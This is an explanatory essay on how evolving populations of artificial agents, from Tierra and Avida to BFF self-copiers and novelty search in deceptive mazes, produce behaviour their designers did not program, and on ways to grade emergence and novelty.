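# Unprogrammed Invention and Capability Gain in Evolving Populations of Artificial Agents

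## How populations of artificial agents evolve and what their designers fix

An evolving population of artificial agents is a set of programs or simulated creatures that pass a description of themselves from parent to offspring with small changes, while selection keeps some lines and ends others. In this field, "agent" can mean a list of eighty machine instructions that only copies itself, a small neural network that steers a dot across a grid, or a language model that exchanges messages with neighbouring agents. Researchers breed such agents to solve engineering problems, or to observe evolution in a system where they can save every ancestor.

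Some of these populations have produced behaviour that nobody programmed. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 90 first-hand accounts from people who run such experiments and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Some of the evolved solutions exploited bugs the programmers did not know about, and others did things the experimenters had thought impossible. Whether any such result counts as new depends first on how the population works and what people built into it.

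### From Core War to language models

The field grew out of Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs in a simplified assembly language (the low-level instructions that a processor executes), and the programs compete for control of a simulated memory. As Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida*, Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful Core War programs were the ones that copied themselves. In 1990 he built a variant, Core World, whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction in place of the right one. It failed because the programs began copying code into each other until no working self-copier survived. A year later the biologist Thomas Ray solved this problem with Tierra, where a program has to allocate memory before writing to it, so stray copying cannot destroy its neighbours. Chris Adami then tried to get Tierra's programs to do arithmetic by rewarding them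 with processor time. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started Avida, which gives each program its own memory and records far more of what happens.

Other researchers replaced the evolving code with neural networks. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a world with thousands of network-controlled agents, and Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. More recently, *Digital Red Queen* (2026) returns to Core War and uses language models to evolve the competing programs. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language models control the agents themselves, which gather energy on a grid, reproduce, die and leave texts for others to read. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points to projects such as Spore.fun, whose agents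 keep their own memories and economic resources and reproduce with limited human intervention.

### The evolutionary loop

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave three conditions for evolution, which much of this literature repeats: replication, variation, and competition in which some variants do better than others. None of these requires DNA, so a computer can meet all three with a description it can copy, a source of copying errors, and some process that removes agents.

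The inherited description differs between systems. In Tierra and Avida, it is the program, which serves as both genome and body. For the agents of Bejjani and colleagues, it is the neural network's weights, the 10,000 to 25,000 numbers that determine how an agent turns what it senses into an action. A newborn receives its parent's weights with a little random noise added to each. Language-model agents can inherit code, a prompt or a list of character traits. In *TerraLingua*, the underlying model stays frozen and offspring inherit a mutated version of the parent's traits.

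Systems also differ in whether the programs copy themselves or the simulator copies them. A Tierra program has to find its own beginning and end, calculate its length, reserve space and copy itself there one instruction at a time, so a mutation can break or change the copying machinery. Bejjani and colleagues (2025) made reproduction a single action that the simulator carries out. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that this difference is decisive, because anyone who writes a simulator that does the copying must also have decided in advance what gets selected. The 2025 experiment suggests that he overstated it. Bejjani and colleagues set the amount of resources needed to produce an offspring, but they did not specify which way of getting those resources should win.

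### A worked example

Take a program of 80 instructions, the length of Ray's first Tierra program, and suppose that each instruction has a 0.25% chance of going wrong when copied. That is the rate which Lenski, Ofria and colleagues set for Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. The expected number of mutations per copy is 80 × 0.0025 = 0.2. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.9975⁸⁰, or about 82%. Roughly 16% of copies carry exactly one error and fewer than 2% carry more. (Tierra itself ran cooler, at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The Avida experiment ran hotter than the example, since it added insertions and deletions, each with a 5% chance per copy.)

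Avida's standard language has 26 instructions, and an error replaces an instruction with any of the other 25 with equal probability, so a given substitution at a given position happens about once in 10,000 copies. In a population of 3,600 programs, the size used in that experiment, with each program copied once per generation, it happens about every three generations. Two given substitutions occur together about once in 100 million copies, or about every 28,000 generations. The whole Avida run lasted 15,873 generations, measured by the ancestor's pace of reproduction. Both substitutions are therefore unlikely to occur in the same copy during such a run, but one can easily follow the other if programs with the first become common.

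Selection can make a rare variant common. Suppose a variant leaves 10% more offspring than everything else while the population stays the same size. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of variant to non-variant by 1.1. For the variant to grow from 1% of the population to half, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1. Solving 1.1ᵗ = 99 gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. The variant's share grows slowly at first, reaching only 9% after 24 generations, and then climbs to half in the next 24.

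This arithmetic assumes that the variant is already established. A new mutation starts in one individual, and *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* explains that steady growth is the wrong model at that stage, because random fluctuation easily wipes out even very good variants while they are rare. Haldane's formula is a rule of thumb for the chance that a single mutant with a small advantage s eventually takes over, which is roughly 2s in the standard case. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* extends it to a wider family of models. A mutant with a 10% advantage has a one in five chance, so most such mutants die out. Thirty-six copies, which is 1% of 3,600, are nearly safe, since the chance that all 36 lines die out is about 0.03% if their fates are independent.

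Most mutations in Avida are harmful or have no effect, and Lenski and colleagues report that only a small fraction are beneficial.

### Written scores and implicit selection

A fitness function is a score, written by the designers, that determines which agents reproduce. Genetic algorithms, which engineers use to evolve solutions to problems, rely on one. In Ofria and Wilke's description, the algorithm generates random candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps a subset chosen mainly by score, varies the survivors through random changes or recombination, and repeats from the scoring step until a solution is good enough. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a legged robot to walk might score each controller by how far the robot goes before it falls. They compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides what a good horse is.

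Implicit selection uses no score, and whatever survives and copies itself persists. When Tierra's memory is about 80% full, a routine named the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and a program that makes errors moves up. In the 2023 neuroevolution study, birth and death follow from an agent's simulated physiology. An agent that meets the minimum conditions reproduces, and the system never ranks it against the others.

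Ray believed that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because evolving programs would discover ways of living off each other that no designer would think to reward. He had good grounds for expecting such discoveries, but his claim about the limits of artificial selection has held up less well. One group of the surprises that Lehman and colleagues collected came from experiments with a written fitness function, and they arose because the function did not measure what its author had in mind.

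A designer's settings can also bias implicit selection. In Tierra, an exponent determines how a program's processor time scales with its length, and it can push an entire run towards smaller or larger programs without scoring any of them. If every program gets the same amount of time, short programs win because they finish copying sooner. If time is proportional to length, size stops mattering, and if it grows faster than length, long programs have the advantage.

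Avida falls in between. Its programs must copy themselves to persist, as in Tierra, but in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, a program that performed one of nine logic functions also ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the easiest and 32 for the hardest. The experimenters chose these rewards but did not specify how a program would come to earn them.

### Evolution, learning and self-play

Evolved agents and trained agents gain their abilities through different mechanisms, and we can learn different things from their successes. Popular accounts tend to group them together because both start out clumsy and end up capable of things that nobody specified.

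In evolution, the heritable description changes at reproduction, and the population improves because some lineages (chains of ancestors and descendants) leave more copies than others. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues show this unusually clearly because they have no memory and their weights stay the same from birth to death. An agent that wanders away from water dies of thirst without learning anything, and the behavior becomes rarer only because relatives with slightly different weights leave more offspring.

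Learning happens within one agent's lifetime. In reinforcement learning, its best-known form in this area, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. No agent has to die or reproduce for this to happen. In self-play, agents learn by competing against copies of themselves or against rivals that are also learning. Their opponents get harder to beat as they improve, which can look much like an evolutionary arms race.

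The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2019), probably the most famous case of agents discovering tools in a simulated world, is an example of learning rather than evolution. A few hiders learned to use objects to evade seekers, and as Bejjani and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning trained both sides on a fixed task. Bejjani and colleagues also discuss Neural MMO, a large multi-agent game that is easy to mistake for an ecology. Its agents train only to survive, but their number is capped (up to 128 at once in the experiments) and no generation inherits from the one before.

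Language-model agents complicate this. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as such a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools, tracks state and loops through reasoning, acting and observing. The paper's general definition of an agent also requires it to use feedback to adapt how it acts. The individual creatures in the 2025 grid world would not meet this definition, though their lineages might.

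A population of language-model agents can change through several channels. The model learns from human writing before the run begins. During the run, an agent can adapt to what it reads and remembers, pass its traits to offspring with mutation, and leave texts that influence agents other than its descendants. *TerraLingua* describes the inheritance of traits and the influence of texts as separate systems of inheritance, one biological and one cultural. It also draws on an older distinction between extrinsic evolution, where people impose variation and selection from outside, and intrinsic evolution, where both arise from the system's own dynamics. It counts its persistent texts as a route to intrinsic evolution. In *Digital Red Queen*, the model's past training also affects how variants are made. Unlike a random copying error, a new Core War program written by a language model may draw a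 good deal on human programming practice.

### What the designers fix

Whatever the mechanism, designers fix five things before a run starts: the rules of the world, the primitives (the instructions, actions and sensors that agents can combine), the starting agents, the selection rule and the length of the run. Three of the systems above compare as follows.

| | Tierra, Ray | Avida, Lenski and colleagues | Grid world, Bejjani and colleagues |
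|---|---|---|---|
| World | Shared memory for 60,000 instructions; programs may read and run a neighbour's code but not overwrite it | 3,600 cells, one program in each | Up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells with water, energy and biomass, in six terrains |
| Primitives | 32 instructions | 26 instructions, one of them a logic operation | Four sensors; actions for resting, moving, eating, attacking and reproducing |
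| Starting agents | One 80-instruction self-copier | 3,600 identical 50-instruction self-copiers | Networks with random weights |
| Selection rule | The reaper deletes programs when memory fills up | Processor time depends on genome length and rewards; each newborn replaces a neighbour or its parent | Death when health reaches zero; offspring cost resources |
| Length of run | Counted in instructions executed, about 12 million an hour on Ray's laptop | 100,000 updates, at about 30 instructions per program each | 2 million steps, or until extinction |

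Some of these choices affect what evolves more than they seem to. Ray designed Tierra's language so that mutated programs would often still run. In the language of Core War, many instructions contain numbers, and by his count this turns a nominal set of ten instructions into about 10¹¹ distinct ones, most of them useless in any given spot. He removed the numbers and reduced the set to 32. The Avida ancestor needed only 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself efficiently. The other 35 did nothing when executed, so many mutations could change the program without breaking it. In the grid world, the attack action was available from the first step, as was the rule that a dead agent drops its resources where it stood. Agents evolved to use the two together and prey on one another.

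Designers have the least control over variation. Avida's experimenters set the error rates, but a program with a faulty copying routine may also skip part of its own code or copy it twice. Ofria and Wilke call these errors "implicit mutations" and identify them as the only kind that experimenters cannot easily control, except by discarding the offspring that carry them. Parasitic programs that appeared in Tierra also copied inaccurately, moving pieces of code from one creature to another. Ray reports that once a community had reached that state, it could keep evolving without his random bit flips.

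## What it means for behaviour to go beyond the program

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of all machines, a program that seems to invent something is only following instructions.

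Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to the objection. First he restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him because people do not see all the consequences of what they know. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls this restatement peculiar, and it does change the subject from origination to surprise. A pocket calculator can surprise someone who has added up wrongly, but we would not say it originated the sum.

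Turing's second reply was that machines might learn. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in one above a critical size it keeps growing, and he asked whether a machine could behave like the larger pile. This reply suits evolving populations better than his first, because their programmers write a starting point and a procedure for changing it.

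### Entailed, written and foreseen

Lovelace's remark can mean that the code entails a given behaviour, that someone wrote the behaviour into the code, or that the coder foresaw it. All three are true of a payroll program that works as intended, which makes them easy to confuse.

The code entails a behaviour if the behaviour follows from the program, its starting state and its inputs, including random seeds. This is true of everything a working computer does. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), a search for self-copying programs in random code, points out a formal consequence. The simulation's random numbers come from a deterministic generator, so the Kolmogorov complexity of anything it produces (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) cannot exceed the size of the simulation program, beyond what is needed to specify the seed and the number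 of steps. Lovelace was right about every program in this sense, so entailment does not distinguish an evolving population from a payroll system.

Reading the code usually shows whether someone wrote a behaviour into it. This is a narrower question than whether anyone foresaw the behaviour, which depends on the person.

In Tierra, some of the behaviour that nobody programmed was expected and some was not. Nobody wrote a routine for making programs shorter, but Ray thought selection would presumably favour programs that copied themselves with less processor time, and it did. The smallest needed 22 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80, and reproduced almost six times as fast. Nobody wrote the parasites either, but Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had "no idea" they would appear. Programmers also fail to foresee what an ordinary bug will do, even though they wrote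 the code themselves.

### Weak emergence

Some behaviour can't be predicted without running the program. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule that updates the system's small parts, together with the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation. Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

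His simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

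Bedau also describes an evolving population, based on a model by Norman Packard, in which agents gather resources on a grid and each agent carries a gene for its own mutation rate. The rates wandered when there was no selection, but under selection they fell to between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, close to the rates at which populations with a fixed rate had done best. At step 333,333 of one run, the researchers scrambled every agent's behavioural genes. The mutation rates rose while the population recovered and then fell again, although nothing in the model controls the average rate.

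Bedau considers the objection that his definition counts too many things as emergent. Whether a random Life grid has an odd number of live cells after 10,000 steps is probably weakly emergent, but it is of no interest. Bedau gives the example of a knife's ability to slice bread, which might be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules. He accepts all this and replies that weak emergence is the norm in complex systems, so the task is to pick out the cases that matter. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that calling an evolved behaviour "emergent" does little to show that it is important.

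Bedau knew of no proof that there is no shortcut to working out the R pentomino's fate, and he relied on the fact that nobody had found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection from Wilson (2013), that a definition based on what one cannot derive describes our knowledge rather than the world. If Wilson is right, weak emergence comes close to meaning "not foreseen". Bedau's claim that even an ideal calculator would need to simulate the system is meant to block this objection, but it works only where no shortcut exists.

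### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a much stricter standard in 2001, the Lovelace test. To pass, a machine must produce an output through a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must also be unable to explain how the machine produced the output by appealing to its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

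It is hard to see how a program could pass this test. If the process is repeatable, the designer can run it again, stop it at any step and inspect the memory. A complete trace is a kind of explanation, and if it counts, every program fails. The test could instead require an explanation that a person can grasp, and Bedau concedes that derivations by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey. But then a program might pass just because it is very large, even if it did nothing original. Good record-keeping also makes a program less likely to pass, because an experimenter who saves every ancestor can explain more of the results.

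### Four grades

Behaviour can go beyond the program by degrees, between the extremes of "everything is entailed" and "nobody can explain it". The degree depends on what the designers supplied and what the population did with it.

| Grade | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The designers wrote a routine for the behaviour | The routine is in the simulator or the starting agents |
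| Recombined | Agents use listed primitives in a sequence nobody wrote | A trace of the sequence, and no matching routine in the original code |
| Found in the world | The behaviour relies on a feature of the world that nobody listed as an action, sensor or resource | The behaviour fails when experimenters remove the feature |
| New primitive | Something the population produced now works as a single unit for other agents to build on | Other agents use it whole and fail without it |

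When agents exploit a bug in a simulator, the bug counts as a feature found in the world. On a strict reading, the last grade requires the basic instruction set to change, but on a looser reading it is enough that agents can treat a complicated product of evolution as if it were one instruction.

Ray used a different scheme, from the theorist Peter Cariani, which distinguishes three kinds of emergence. Syntactic emergence is a change in the computation, and any program that modifies itself can show it. Semantic emergence is a change in what the symbols inside the system stand for. Pragmatic emergence, which Cariani ranked highest, is a change in the criteria that control selection. Ray claimed that Tierra showed all three.

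### Tierra's parasites

Ray wrote the ancestor to debug his simulator and gave it no ability beyond copying itself. It finds places in memory by pattern. Two of Tierra's 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve as the 0s and 1s of short patterns, or templates. To jump somewhere, a program gives a template and the system searches outwards for the nearest complementary one, with 0s and 1s swapped. The ancestor copies itself as follows:

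1. It looks for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, and 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory that size.
3. It calls its copy procedure, marked 1100, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a divide instruction, which gives the offspring its own processor and removes the parent's right to write there. Then it requests another block.

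The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and later ones take 813, because the program does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 instructions, this scripted copying has produced about 375 copies, which fill the memory to the level at which the simulator starts deleting programs.

Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the template 1100. If a mutation flips its lowest bit, the template becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring, which Ray named 0045aaa, has no copy procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone.

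0045aaa can reproduce next to an intact program. When it calls the copy procedure, the search for the template 1100 continues past its own boundary, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If the search finds the template in a neighbour, 0045aaa uses its own processor to run the neighbour's code and copy itself. The neighbour loses nothing directly, but it now has a smaller and faster competitor. Once the parasites outnumber their hosts, most of the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the queue for deletion, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

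Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray put the parasite 0045aaa into a soup between two copies of one such host, 0079aab, it reproduced for a while and then died out. In the same experiment with the ancestor as the host, it survived indefinitely. A later parasite of 51 instructions, 0051aao, could coexist with 0079aab, but 14 other parasites of that length could not invade.

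Other hosts exploited parasites. The hyperparasite 0080gai differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and two changes matter most. Its copy procedure jumps into its own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, and it measures itself again after each copy. When a parasite runs this procedure, the hyperparasite's address and length are loaded into the parasite's processor, which then makes hyperparasites from that point on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass a jump along. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between these programs and captured the jumps.

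Ray had written the instruction set, the template search, the sharing of processor time, the deletion queue, the mutation rates and the ancestor. Parasitism also depends on his decision to let programs execute each other's code. He was open about this, saying that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. He had not written any routine for borrowing a neighbour's code, resisting a borrower or capturing its processor. (One relationship was his own work. He cut the ancestor by hand into two programs that could reproduce only together, and he did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved.)

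All of the parasite's own instructions come from the ancestor, so it is at least a recombination. But it also uses its neighbour's copy procedure, which no list of resources included. Ray had permitted this use, so the parasite is a weak case of finding something in the world. The hyperparasite is a stronger case because it gains processor time that the simulator had allotted to another program, and Ray had provided no instruction for transferring that time.

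The parasite also has a new primitive on the loose reading, because it copies itself with a single call to a host's copy procedure, as if copying were a built-in instruction. It fails without hosts. But Ray wrote the original copy procedure, and the parasite evolved a way of using it. Nothing in Tierra qualifies on the strict reading, because the instruction set stayed at 32 instructions throughout.

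Ray bases his case for semantic emergence on a run in which programs lost the template marking their end and instead calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle. His example of pragmatic emergence is parasitism. At first, only efficient copying gave programs an advantage, but once parasites existed, resisting them did too, though nobody had added resistance to a score.

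None of this passes the Lovelace test, since Ray could explain 0045aaa down to a single bit. His explanation of the parasite 0051aao is less complete. It contains seven inserted instructions "of unknown origin", and he inferred from its survival that it evades the hosts' resistance. But this gap in his explanation doesn't show that he couldn't have filled it.

### Self-copying programs from random code

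Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program, so we can't learn from Tierra whether self-copying can arise without being programmed. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this hand-made ancestor with systems in which self-copiers appear on their own, and mentions that Koza had already found some by random search among Lisp programs. *Computational Life* describes the best-known recent example of such a system.

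Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two heads along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and form loops. Zero ends a loop, and the other values do nothing. The "soup" starts with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch the simulator pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte tape, runs it for at most 2¹³ (8,192) steps and separates the halves. Code and data share the tape, so running a pair can rewrite both programs. The simulator never adds, removes or scores programs.

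The researchers detected takeovers by comparing the soup's entropy, calculated byte by byte, with its compressed size. The difference is near zero for random noise, which does not compress, and jumps when copies of one program fill the soup. They also ran three kinds of control, 1,000 times each.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mutation rate 0.024% | 16,000 | 40% |
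| Random, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random plus one hand-written self-copier, stopped early | 128 | 22% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The short runs make it unlikely that self-copiers were usually there from the start. A single self-copier takes over within 128 epochs about a fifth of the time, so if random soups often contained one, far more than three short runs in 1,000 would have shown a takeover. Self-copiers also arose in runs without mutation, so mutation is not necessary. In one run the researchers tagged every byte with its origin and traced the first self-copier to a particular tape at around epoch 2,355. They concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

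Two of the same researchers have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs. It runs a candidate through five rounds of copying beside random neighbours, repeats this on separate tapes, and checks how many bytes survive in their original positions. This let them distinguish a self-copier's first appearance from its takeover of the soup. They also compared letting programs interact with generating them at random.

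| How programs arise | Programs tested per self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, drawn as in the 94,000 case | 990,000 |

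The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads exactly one program length apart. Interaction needed about 53 times as many programs as the best random method. The paper gives a factor of 25, apparently because it counts interactions, each of which changes two programs.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. I think the table supports this, with a qualification. Interaction found self-copiers 88 times faster than mutation that treated all byte values alike, but more slowly than methods that favoured the bytes that were instructions. Those methods relied on a little knowledge that people had to supply. The 2024 controls had shown that interaction was enough to produce a self-copier, but it was a mistake to infer that interaction was the main reason one appeared.

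If programs mutate separately, no program can take over the soup by filling it with copies of itself. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces beyond a set limit, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. Even with all copying forbidden, a self-copier appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million epochs.

Nobody wrote the BFF self-copiers, but the researchers were looking for them, so they were hardly unforeseen. They recombine a byte-copying instruction and a loop that the language already had. Their takeover of the soup comes closer to a new primitive than anything in Tierra, although the language's ten instructions stay the same. Before the takeover, programs in the soup copy bytes and stray fragments. Afterwards they copy whole programs, which can then compete.

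How impressive this is depends very much on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a one-byte instruction, run on its own, copies itself into the neighbouring program. Self-copying was very nearly scripted in that version, and almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Programs that copied whole tapes then built on the one-byte copier, a modest example of evolution using its own product as a part.

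On an emulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor, the early self-copiers relied on a feature of their environment, the starting position of the stack, a temporary store. The emulator started each run with the stack at the far end of the shared memory, so a program that saved values to the stack wrote them into its neighbour. Programs that used the processor's block-copy instructions usually replaced these early self-copiers later.

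In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no self-copying program arose in billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread quickly when the researchers added them. The shortest they managed to write was 60 bytes long. No self-copier arose in a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes, either. The researchers suspect that the length of the self-copiers is a large part of the reason, but do not expect it to be the only one.

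## Novelty and surprise

A behaviour is new only relative to a reference set of earlier cases. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, uses "psychological creativity" for ideas that are new to the person who has them and "historical creativity" for ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Her example of psychological creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl still had to come up with it.

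With evolving populations, we also have to ask whether a behaviour was new to the designers. Tierra's first parasite was new both to the population and to Ray, although parasitism had long existed in nature. Parasites kept appearing in later runs, where they were new to the population but no longer to Ray. The self-copiers that arose from random code were new to the soup, but the researchers could already write such programs by hand.

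Each kind of novelty needs different evidence. A complete record of the run can show whether the population had produced a behaviour before. To tell whether the behaviour was new to the designers, we need to know what they expected, ideally from a prediction they wrote down beforehand. Historical novelty is the hardest to establish because nobody can check everything that people and nature have already produced.

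### Surprise depends on the observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from one's expectations, and call it part of the experimenter's subjective experience. One of their stories shows that it depends on the observer. Carole Knibbe was working on Aevol, a model of genome evolution, and found that both the coding and non-coding parts of genomes were longer when mutation rates were lower. She thought the result was trivial, but when she mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret, he told her it was a scoop, because theory had predicted the pattern only for the coding part.

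Novelty without surprise is very common. Many mutants in Avida are programs that have never existed before, and nobody finds them remarkable. A result can also be surprising when it is not historically new. Aevol reproduced Drake's rule, a relation between genome size and mutation rate that biologists already knew from microbes, though nobody had built the rule into the model.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An event can be improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. An idea can belong to a familiar style even though nobody had realised the style allowed it. An idea can also seem impossible until someone has it.

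### A score for novelty

Measuring novelty requires choosing a reference set and a way to compare behaviours. The best-known measure comes from novelty search, an algorithm that selects agents for behaving differently instead of for getting closer to a goal. Lehman and colleagues trace the algorithm to an accident on Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing which ones reproduce. Kenneth Stanley was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make.

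Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give each new behaviour x a novelty score equal to its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. The designers choose k and the distance measure. The record consists of the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that scored above a threshold when they appeared. Without the archive, a population could return to behaviours it had abandoned and receive credit for them again.

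Suppose robots explore a maze, we describe each robot's behaviour by where it stops, and k is 3. Four earlier robots stopped at (4, 8), (5, 8), (6, 8) and (1, 1). The goal is at (7, 10), behind a wall. Robot P stops at (7, 9), in a dead end just below the goal, and robot Q stops at (5, 4), far from the goal.

P's three nearest neighbours are 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16 away, so its score is 2.27. Q's are 4, 4.12 and 4.12 away, so its score is 4.08. A fitness function that rewards closeness to the goal would favour P, while novelty search favours Q. If Q then enters the archive, the next robot to stop at the same place scores 2.71, because its nearest neighbour, Q, is at distance zero. Once three robots on record have stopped there, a fourth scores zero.

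This measures how new a behaviour is to the population, regardless of what the designers expected, what anyone has done elsewhere, or whether the behaviour is useful. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that earns credit for falling over in a new way. They hope the robot will eventually run out of new ways to fall and have to take a step.

### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on mazes whose dead ends lead close to the goal. A simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network used these readings to turn the robot and drive it forward. The networks evolved through NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over generations.

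In one version of the experiment, selection favoured robots that finished closer to the goal. This turned the dead ends into traps, because a robot at the end of one scored well and had to move further from the goal before it could do better. Lehman and Stanley call such a fitness function deceptive. The other version also used NEAT but selected for novelty, and checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to stop the run. Novelty search evolved successful robots in significantly fewer evaluations. In a second task, it also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

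Novelty search does not have to try every possible network, because a huge number of networks can steer the robot to the same place, and these count as one behaviour if only final position matters. The method still becomes less reliable as mazes get harder. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which treats surprise as a separate basis for selection, also tested novelty search on four mazes. Novelty search succeeded 49 times on the medium maze and 48 times on the hard one, but only 39 and 24 times on two harder mazes. The best value of k was 15 for the first two mazes and 10 for the hardest.

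The choice of behaviour description matters more than k. If we describe P and Q only by their horizontal position, their ranking reverses:

| | Robot P, at (7, 9) | Robot Q, at (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Novelty, by final position | 2.27 | 4.08 |
| Novelty, by horizontal position only | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Neither robot's behaviour has changed, but Q now looks like a repeat of the robots that stopped at (4, 8), (5, 8) and (6, 8). *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the hardest part of novelty search, and *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that the choice of description directly affects how well the method works.

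Final position is a suitable description of behaviour in the maze because the goal is itself a position. A population that keeps reaching new places in an enclosed maze has a good chance of reaching the goal. The designers therefore supply some useful knowledge about the task even though they don't reward progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley also tried descriptions with more dimensions and found the same advantage, so it doesn't depend on choosing final position. But they recommend the method for problems where there is an intuitive way to describe behaviour and where the task limits what an agent can do. In an open field, a robot could keep scoring as novel by driving further away.

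The result also doesn't show that objectives in general are a poor guide. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides the maze into regions and treats the reward earned in each region as a separate objective. It selects parents by lexicase selection, which considers the objectives one at a time in random order. Performance improved as the number of objectives increased, and with 16 and 64 objectives the method beat MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best agent found for each type of behaviour. MAP-Elites is only a relative of novelty search, but the comparison suggests that much of the trouble comes from reducing the whole task to one misleading number. The regions, like the final positions, build in the designers' assumption that location matters.

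### Novelty relative to a model

In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) judge novelty by how much our description of a system has to change to accommodate something new. A distance score, by contrast, treats a slightly longer leg and the first wing as differing only in degree. In their scheme, a model describes the system's parts and how they relate, and a meta-model is the set of concepts available for building such models. They compare the meta-model to the key of a map, which lists the symbols the map can use.

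In one classification, a novelty is a variation if the model can already describe it, as when a finch's beak gets larger. An innovation requires a change to the model but no new concepts, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence requires a change to the meta-model. The main example is a new level of organisation, as when single cells form a multicellular organism.

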